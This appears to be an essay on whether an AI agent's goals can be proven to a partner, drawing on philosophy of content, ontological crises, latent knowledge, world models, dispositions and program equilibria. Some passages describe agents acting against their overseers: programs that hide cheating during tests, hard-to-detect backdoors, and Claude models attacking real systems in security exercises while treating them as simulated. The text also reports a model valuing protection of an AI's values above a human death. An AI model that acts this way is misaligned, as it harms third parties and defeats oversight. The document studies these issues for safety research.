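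Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words. Jane believes she has arthritis in her thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. If she had grown up where people also used "arthritis" for thigh ailments, she would have had a different belief, and a true one, even if nothing inside her were different. Similarly, if an agent stores its goals as English sentences, a proof that the sentence "treat the patient's arthritis" controls the agent would need a further premise about how people use "arthritis" to establish what the goal is.

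The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* cites a 2009 survey in which 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism, and 20% favored the opposing view.

Jerry Fodor accepted Putnam's argument but thought that duplicates still share a "narrow" content, a function that takes a context and returns what the thought is about in that context. The mouse's narrow content might return "cheese" for a cage where cheese raises v, and "cotton wool" for a cage where only cotton wool does. A proof from the code could probably establish at most a statement of the form "in any surroundings where v tracks X, this program pursues X". The partner would have to supply the surroundings, and would still need a theory of content to say what "tracks" means.

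### When an agent changes its model of the world

An agent's description of its surroundings can change even when the surroundings don't. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world.

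The agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models include. But then the mouse's goal would be a high v, and the magnet would satisfy it perfectly. De Blanc rejects this option because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

de Blanc's alternative is to translate. If U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives a utility to each new state s. When φ is uncertain which old state corresponds to s, it returns probabilities, and the agent takes the average utility.

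To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction. One can then translate a state from one model into the other, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps, this prediction is close to the one made directly in the first model, for every action and for what the agent will see. A computer searches for the pair with the smallest total error.

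In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the ends to the ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matches the new middle square to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

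The agent's original goal was to stand at the right end, and de Blanc's map preserves it. The table also includes goals for the old second and third squares. It compares the map with a simpler rule that numbers squares from the left and gives the extra fifth square a utility of 0.

| Old goal | New utilities by de Blanc's map | New utilities by counting from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Square 2 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
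| Square 3 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Square 4 (right end) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

An agent that wanted to be on square 3 will now go to square 4 under de Blanc's map, but will stay on square 3 if squares are matched by counting from the left. De Blanc's criterion rules out counting from the left because it matches a square in the middle of the new corridor to one where the agent would have seen the right end. But if the programmer meant "three steps from the left end", counting would give the right answer. De Blanc concedes that standing one step short of the end is just about plausible.

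A proof that an agent kept its goal when it changed its model therefore needs the map as a premise. The search for a map can stop at any of several answers, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* raises a similar difficulty about human goals. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than the light reaching their eyes. In a mathematical model of a person, these things are latent variables, which the person's observations don't fully determine. Wentworth asks what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to these variables.

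A goal may refer to something that doesn't exist. For example, a person might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. The word "tree" is more likely to refer to something real, because an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. An AI trying to help a person may predict the world badly if it uses that person's model, but a better model may lack the variables the person cares about.

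Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the best answer so far in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain the observations with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

Suppose the observations are two crumbs from the same cheese, either cheddar or brie, and Alice's variable is the variety. This variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions.

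- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the variety, one crumb gives her no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either crumb alone is enough to identify the variety.

Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it has to account for everything each crumb reveals about the other. Each crumb reveals the variety, so Bob's variable must determine it too, even if Bob thinks in terms of proteins and has no word for cheddar.

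Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of one crumb as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's no matter which crumb he describes, then each crumb alone must determine her variable.

The theorem is less useful in the mouse example, because it compares variables only on the observations that the agents share. In the training cage, cheese and its smell always occur together, so a variable for one determines a variable for the other. To tell cheese from its smell, Alice and Bob would also have to agree about jars and cotton wool. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly and that they divide up the observations in the same way. For many sets of observations,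 no natural latent exists.

*The Plan*, an end-of-2025 update on this research, calls natural latents a major foothold but lists several gaps. The most important one for a partner is that nobody knows in general how a neural network represents structure it has learned from the world. A commenter objects that concepts like love and humor may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not share them.

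*A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes the standard examples for being gases, dogs and trees, and rarely anything like friendship or loyalty. One reader doubts that the method works even for chairs, which vary greatly in shape and mainly share the fact that one person can sit on them. The concept of "a fair trade" seems much more like the concept of a chair than like the temperature of a gas.

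### Asking the agent what it knows

If an agent's model is better than its partner's, the partner might ask it whether there is cheese in the jar, but getting an honest answer is difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine training a model to predict what cameras will show, then using it to search for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine even though the predictor may have all the information needed to recognize the tampering.

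One could train the predictor to answer questions by rewarding correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes two things the predictor might learn to be. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two give the same answers when people judge correctly, but differ when someone has tampered with the camera. If training reliably produced the direct translator, programmers could specify the goal as choosing plans that make "yes" the honest answer to "Is there cheese in the jar?"

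In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding an AI's answers can't guarantee that it learns to predict what is true rather than what people believe. In their example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss certain subtle bugs in other code. An AI that predicts correctness and one that predicts the engineer's opinion then get the same rewards in training. If the training process doesn't favor either of two AIs that perform equally well, it may produce either one.

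The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, because then every AI that earns the most reward in all circumstances predicts the engineer's opinion. But Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same.

The impossibility theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and real training processes favor some solutions over others, such as those that are easy to learn. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability, which could distinguish AIs that give identical answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. This may help in practice, but the training still rewards only answers, so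 it doesn't guarantee that the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is right.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the AI use the same variables, and leave other cases to future work. They ask what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model. Defining an honest answer in that case would require at least a partial solution to the pointers problem.

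### Why a proof about outcomes needs a world model

A theorem that the mouse will get cheese has to mention cheese, so it needs a mathematical description of a world with cheese in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes this requirement explicit. As in other formal verification, a verifier checks a system against a specification and a model of its environment, which the paper calls the world model. The resulting guarantee is quantitative and holds only relative to that model.

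Suppose that, in the world model, only cheese can raise v above 5. If the mouse always reaches a place where v is above 5, it provably always gets cheese. A more cautious model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the smell coming from cotton wool. Under that model, the same program has a guarantee of only 98%. If the partner is 90% confident that the cautious model is accurate, it can be at least 88% confident that the mouse will get cheese (0.9 × 0.98). The proof doesn't establish the 90%, which has to be justified separately.

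Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model that covers every effect that matters to the specification, though it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should err on the side of allowing too much. A model for the mouse could allow anything to give off the smell of cheese. A verifier would then be unable to certify that the mouse gets cheese, which is the right result for a mouse that can't tell cheese from other things with that smell.

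Checking the world model is difficult because realistic applications have no correct model to compare it with, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out. Good predictions aren't enough, Yu (2026) emphasizes in *Towards Safe World Models*, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates. In the training cage, a model in which cheese raises v would also predict as well as one in which any scented object does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyze, and measure the error between the two. That would help with differences between the models, but not with anything both leave out.

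Fisher and colleagues avoided these problems by verifying only an agent's decisions, which leaves open what the words in its beliefs refer to.

### When two agents have the same goal

Suppose two trading programs both have a proven goal of increasing "profit". One counts the cash it has received minus the cash it has spent. The other counts the change in the value of everything it owns, including money that customers owe it. As long as every customer pays on delivery, the two numbers are equal. But if a customer offers to pay 100 next year for goods that cost 60 to supply now, the first program would record the deal as a loss of 60 this year and the second as a gain of 40, ignoring interest and the risk of default.

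The claim that the programs have the same goal has no definite meaning without a translation between their variables. The translation could specify, for example, that profit includes debts, and identify debts by contracts that both programs can read. It must also specify which situations it covers and what happens outside them, such as when a customer offers to pay in a currency that only one program recognizes. As with the formal measures of goal-directedness, the choice of variables can determine the result, in this case whether the goals count as the same.

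The programs can have the same goal even if one predicts that a customer will probably default and the other predicts that it will pay. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes matching predictions because it has to guarantee that a translation exists when nobody has written one down. If the programs write one themselves, they need to agree only on what each variable means in each possible situation. They could then prove that, after translation, both utility functions rank every outcome in the same order.

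## Goals that show only in some situations

A proof that a program has a goal covers only the situations that the theorem mentions. Written out, the theorem is "for every context c in C, the policy serves G". A context is everything about the situation that the agent could respond to, and C is a set of contexts that somebody chose. If C contains only quiet cages, the theorem gives a partner no information about what the mouse will do in a noisy one. (Formal measures of goal-directedness have a similar weakness, since they count only the situations that the agent visits.)

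C gets large quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the light is on and whether another mouse is nearby, give 1,048,576 contexts. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. Someone who has the code can often get by with far fewer tests. If the program reads only the position of the cheese and the signal from a microphone, the other features can't affect its moves, so a proof can ignore them. This shortcut is much less useful for a neural network, which usually mixes all its inputs.

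Testers can also forget a feature. Suppose they try every combination of the twenty features in a laboratory where no bell ever rings. The bell is a twenty-first feature, so there are 2,097,152 contexts, and the testers have not tried the half in which it rings. Someone reading the code would at least notice that the agent takes input from a microphone.

### A mouse that runs from a bell

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese when its cage is quiet and to its nest when a bell rings. Anyone can read its whole policy, but there are at least four ways to describe what it wants.

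- It wants cheese, with an exception for bells.
- It has two goals, cheese and the nest, and the bell switches between them.
- It has one conditional goal, which is to be at the cheese if the cage is quiet and in the nest if a bell is ringing.
- It wants to eat and to stay alive, and it believes that a bell means a cat is coming.

Experience could count against the description that mentions cats. If the mouse hears the bell every day for a year and no cat comes, a belief about cats ought to weaken, and the mouse should start going to the cheese. If it still runs to the nest, either its belief is very resistant to evidence or it has no such belief.

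The other descriptions are harder to tell apart, because a utility function can depend on the whole history of what an agent has seen and done, including whether it heard a bell. As with the greedy planner, one such function rewards whatever the mouse's program makes it do in each context. If a goal can depend only on where the mouse ends up, the mouse changes goals when the bell rings, but if a goal can also depend on the bell, the mouse has the same goal throughout.

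This is more than a question of wording, because utility functions that lead to the same moves in the cage can place different values on the bell itself. Under every function in the table, the mouse goes to the cheese when the bell is silent and to the nest when it rings.

| | Quiet, at cheese | Quiet, in nest | Bell, at cheese | Bell, in nest | If the mouse gets a switch for the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
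| Function A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | it has no reason to use it |
| Function B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | it turns the bell off |
| Function C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | it turns the bell on |

The mouse's behavior in the original cage can't distinguish these functions, because the mouse can't affect the bell there. The difference could matter a lot to a partner. A trading program that is fair whenever an auditor is present might be indifferent to audits, or it might spend money to prevent them. A theorem about its trades with and without an audit wouldn't show which is true unless C also included situations where the program can influence whether an audit happens.

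### Masks and finks

On the dispositional reading, wanting cheese is a disposition, and philosophers have found dispositions hard to define, even for an object as simple as a glass. The simplest analysis is that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several kinds of counterexample. In one, a fragile glass in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but most people would say it is still fragile. The packing is a "mask", which blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition.

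A "fink" removes the disposition itself when the stimulus arrives. C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, although it would not conduct electricity if touched. David Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing, so a fink can be an ordinary device.

A mask and a fink could produce identical policies in two mice. In the mouse with the mask, the planner keeps choosing the path to the cheese while the bell rings, but a reflex overrides it and sends the mouse to the nest. In the mouse with the fink, the bell deletes the planner's scoring rule and restores it when the ringing stops.

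Finks are more worrying when the hidden disposition is a bad one. Suppose a trading program contains a routine for cheating and unloads the routine whenever it detects a test. The program would pass every test it recognized, but under Lewis's analysis, it is still disposed to cheat. Roughly, on that analysis, a thing has a disposition if it has an internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. Here the property is having the cheating routine, and the stimulus is an opportunity to cheat.

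A partner could therefore require a proof that an edited copy of the program, one that can't unload anything, trades fairly even when a test is under way. The partner would need to know which parts to keep loaded, which is feasible for a program that people wrote to be readable but much harder for a trained network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone who has all of a network's weights can't feasibly detect some kinds of conditional behavior.

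Lewis's analysis deals with finks but not with masks, since the packed glass keeps all its internal properties and still doesn't break. Lewis's answer is to specify the stimulus more precisely, by saying that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing material*. For the mouse, the equivalent is to prove that it goes to the cheese when no bell is ringing, and to leave aside whether it still wants cheese when it runs away. This is good advice for anyone writing a theorem, provided the exceptions are explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' complaint that a phrase like "under standard conditions" can make such a claim empty, because it may come to mean "unless it doesn't", so a partner should be suspicious of a program that provably trades fairly under standard conditions.

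Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask or a fink can be part of the thing that has the disposition. Lewis's main example is a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of other fragile glasses, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. Sungho Choi argues that if the protective mechanism were inside the glass, the glass would not be fragile. Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks and finks should also accept internal ones.

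For software, the answer could depend on where someone draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The few lines of code that override the planner might run on the mouse's own processor or on a computer in the cage that sends it commands by radio. If Choi is right about internal mechanisms and Lewis is right about external ones, the mouse that carries the code isn't disposed to seek cheese while the bell rings, but the mouse that gets the same commands by radio is. This distinction doesn't matter to a partner who will only ever meet the mouse in that cage, but it does matter to one who plans to take the mouse out, because a bell outside the cage will trigger the override only in the mouse that carries the code.

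David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of cases. The packed glass then counts as fragile, because it would break in most of the ways that someone might strike it. But the proportion depends on how one weighs the cases. If all 2,097,152 contexts count equally, the mouse goes to the cheese in 50% of them. If bells ring on one day in a hundred, it goes to the cheese on 99% of days. A partner who suspects that somebody else controls the bell could not rely on either figure.

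### What training leaves open

A program's goal can depend on the context even if nobody wrote an exception into it. In work published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent still navigated competently, but it headed for the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In the training mazes, the agent reached the cheese whenever it reached the corner, so a proof covering only those mazes would have established both "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner".

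Language models face a far wider range of contexts. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, and fitted a utility function to the choices. They reported that the models had coherent values, which stayed stable when the questions were rephrased or translated and were more coherent in larger models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these values also stay stable when the task changes. Five models made the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no task.

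The overall order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But averaged across the models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. Some of this difference could be noise, since the largest of five estimates will always exceed the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it didn't do so for any region when it had no task.

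Rephrasing has a much smaller effect than changing the task. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries is better in some respect, such as having a more interesting culture. For one model, 37% of the comparisons between tasks showed a significant difference, compared with 10% for rephrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

It is less clear that the models' goals changed. A ghostwriter also argues differently in a school essay than on Reddit, without any change in what they want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what users expect. Their conclusion that measured preferences depend on context doesn't require separating the two, but a claim about goals does. This is the same problem as with the bell. A model may have several goals, or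 a single goal of writing what suits the occasion.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models prefer long-term options under eight descriptions of the scenario. The rate varied between descriptions by more than 20 percentage points for some models and hardly at all for others.

A different test is whether a preference extends to better versions of the same thing. A mouse that prefers mild cheddar to a night in the nest, and mature cheddar to mild, should prefer mature cheddar to the nest. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version over the same alternative less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41% of comparisons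 without written reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

If the choices varied at random, a model would be very unlikely to pass all seven steps, so these models do have some consistent preferences. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, so Ajayi and colleagues add measures of the overall trend. But it is also lenient enough to pass a model that always picks whichever option comes first. The experiment presents each pair equally often in both orders, so such a model would choose every version exactly half the time and pass every comparison.

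### Playing a role

A prompt can also tell a model to play a character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside two open-weight models when they play characters. They had each model choose which of two tasks to carry out, then trained a probe to find a direction in its internal activations that predicts its preferences. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, pushing one task's activations along this direction and the other's against it made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the push reduced this to about 1%. The direction comes much closer to passing List's test for a cause of action than anything researchers found in the navigating model.

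The same direction still works when the model plays other characters. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, its preferences ran slightly opposite to those of its usual helpful assistant, with a correlation of −0.15. A probe trained only on the assistant still weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24, whereas a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt made the probe score tasks about cheese more highly. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that belongs to the model whatever character it plays.

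These results suggest a mechanism that selects whatever scores highest, with scores that depend heavily on the prompt. It might be possible to prove from the weights that the mechanism selects the highest-scoring option, but the theorem would leave part of the scoring rule unspecified until someone supplies a prompt. The direction may also track something broader than preference, since it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

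Whether such a system has desires at all depends on how stable its dispositions need to be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires. As evidence that they are, they cite coding agents that break a job into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But such an agent gets its objective from the user's prompt, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider sensitivity to prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies.

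One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires. On this view, a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next is two agents, and only the second wanted to win at chess. A proof about the first agent then doesn't cover the second. A partner could deal with this by treating the weights and a fixed prompt together as the program, and asking for a theorem about every session that starts from them. C would then have to include everything that anyone might type later in the session.

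The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different outputs. On this view, the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The hypothesis could be right, but proving it would do little to reassure a partner, because what pleases the user varies from one user to another, and the partner may not be the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle if desires are defined by internal representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Even under that definition, a representation that guides behavior in one prompt but not in another may not count as a desire.

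### Acting on a belief about the context

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Two others wrote that they were in a simulation. An obvious explanation is that these two had the same goals as ever but were wrong about the context.

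This explanation fits one internal research model fairly well. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and attacked several systems. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point, with and without edits. Without edits, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. When Anthropic added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that the situation was real, it backed off every time. When the added sentence asserted that the situation was simulated, it never did. A neutral sentence raised the figure to 14%, so inserting text has some effect of its own, but the results clearly depended mainly on what the sentence asserted.

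The behavior of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, is harder to explain this way. Researchers reran the episode with added evidence, just before the model committed to this plan, that its surroundings were real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

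The model was also probably less sure than it wrote. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly wrote this in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

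The property "it never attacks a system that it believes is real" might therefore have been nearly true of Mythos 5 during the incident, if we treat its written reasoning as its beliefs. The earlier trading program could satisfy a similar theorem by never forming the belief that a deal harms its partner. Mythos 5 seems to have come close to this, though nobody designed it to, because it kept interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

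Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The runs therefore don't show what these models would do in an environment they believed was real. Testers can't just add real environments to C, because the owners of those systems would bear the risk.

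## What an agent could prove to a partner

The simplest way for an agent to tell a partner its goals is to send a message. In the 1990s, several groups tried to give such messages exact meanings so that programs from different companies could negotiate. One of the main standards, issued in 1997 by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, a program could properly send an "inform" message only if it believed the content and intended the receiver to believe it too.

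### Messages about a state of mind

The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh objected that nobody could check whether a program followed these rules. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), Wooldridge treats the rule for "inform" as a specification, so proving that a program meets it should be an ordinary verification problem. But the specification refers to beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute the kind of mental states FIPA used to programs.

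Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, give the example of old software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange messages with other agents. If it sends a message that an invoice is overdue, nobody can prove that the message is sincere, because there is no definition of when the old software believes anything. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, writes that agents from different builders may work so differently that no uniform method could determine what they all believe and intend.

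Wooldridge solved this by replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that one can define for any program. At each moment, a program is at some line of its code and has certain values in memory. The program *knows* a statement if the statement is true at every moment when the program is at the same line, with the same values in memory, as it is now.

Suppose a shop's program has a variable called "paid". If this variable is 1 only after the bank has confirmed a payment, then a program that reads a 1 knows that the bank has confirmed it. If a customer can also set the variable to 1 by sending a malformed order, the program doesn't know this, even when the bank has confirmed the payment. What a program knows therefore depends on the other programs around it as well as its own code.

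Wooldridge defines four types of message in these terms.

- **Inform:** the sender must know that the content is true.
- **Ask whether:** the sender must not know whether the content is true or false.
- **Commit:** the sender must know that it will perform a certain action before a certain condition becomes true.
- **Refrain:** the sender must know that it won't perform a certain action until a certain condition becomes true.

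In Wooldridge's example, a program sets a counter to 5 and promises not to announce that the counter is above 6 until it equals 7. The program then adds 1 until the counter is above 6, and makes the announcement. The promise follows the rule because the program can reach the announcement only when the counter is 7. The announcement follows the rule because a program always knows the values of its own variables. Right after the line that sets the counter to 5, there is also an instruction to announce that the counter isn't 5, but the program always jumps over it. A proof can account for the jump, whereas someone who searched the code for false announcements would wrongly reject the program.

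Knowledge in this sense is always true, so Wooldridge's rule for "inform" is stricter than FIPA's. A sincere program with a faulty sensor could follow FIPA's rule and break Wooldridge's. Most partners would welcome the stricter rule, since a buyer usually cares more about whether the goods are in stock than whether the seller is sincere. But Wooldridge's language, unlike FIPA's, has no operator for what the sender intends to achieve. A program that promises to deliver by Friday must know that it will deliver by Friday, which is a fact about its future behavior.

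Other researchers kept beliefs and intentions but gave up on covering every program. Vieira and colleagues define messages for AgentSpeak, a language in which beliefs and intentions are data structures, as they are in Gwendolen. They acknowledge that their definitions formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues built a similar language, MABLE, described in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006). Its users choose the rules for each message. A user can require the sender to believe what it sends, in which case an agent that doesn't believe the content has to wait until it does. Under one sample rule, the sender can send anything, and the receiver automatically comes to believe that the sender intends it to believe the content, although nobody has checked whether the sender does.

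Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. Under this approach, a program that sends "I will deliver by Friday" is committed to delivering by Friday, whatever it believes or intends. Anyone who can see the messages and the deliveries can tell whether it kept the commitment. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* also says that outsiders can verify commitments but generally can't determine the mental states of autonomous agents. The main drawback for a partner is that a broken commitment to deliver by Friday is discovered only after Friday, whereas a partner who asks for a proof can refuse the deal beforehand.

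### Cooperating because of a proof

A partner may also want an agent's behavior to depend on the partner's, as in "I will cooperate if you do". Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the first program's payoff.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
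| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each program earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If neither can see the other's code, both will defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Cooperation can be stable if the programs can read each other's code before they choose. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Each gets 3, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching programs. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy would end it.

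FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for agents that wanted to trust their successors. By this theorem, if a system of axioms T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

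Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the code, T can prove that if T proves B, then A is true, because the first FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of B. It can likewise prove that if T proves A, then B is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can derive a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
3. T can therefore prove that if T proves "A and B", then A and B are both true.
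4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot searches through the proofs in T, finds that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, only one statement needs to be proven, that FairBot cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that a proof of this statement would satisfy FairBot's own condition for cooperating, so Löb's theorem applies directly. The copies therefore cooperate, although mutual defection might seem just as consistent. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot cooperating when it finds a proof, rather than when it fails to find one.

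If everything T proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can earn 5 against it. Two FairBots are therefore also a program equilibrium, and a more robust one.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough, but Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-checked theory of programs with such limits. The theory has about 159,000 lines in the proof language Lean, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models.

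### A proof that mentions no goal

No step in the proof refers to either FairBot's goals. FairBot's code doesn't include the payoffs, so it would play the same way even if mutual cooperation earned both players nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues use this fact to construct CupodBot. They take a FairBot with a limit on proof length, which they call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), and exchange "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in its code. CupodBot therefore defects if and only if it can prove that its opponent defects against it. Exchanging the two words throughout the proof above shows that two CupodBots with high enough limits will defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default.

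*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a problem that has since been solved. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

Learning that a program will cooperate with you also gives you little information about how it treats others. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof may use stronger axioms. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against a program that always cooperates and earns 5, whereas FairBot would cooperate and earn 3.

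A partner that knows only that an agent will cooperate with it can't tell whether the agent is FairBot or PrudentBot. This is harmless in a single game, but it would matter if the partner later decided to save effort by cooperating unconditionally, because PrudentBot would then start to exploit it.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies of this program also cooperate, and again the proof is about actions.

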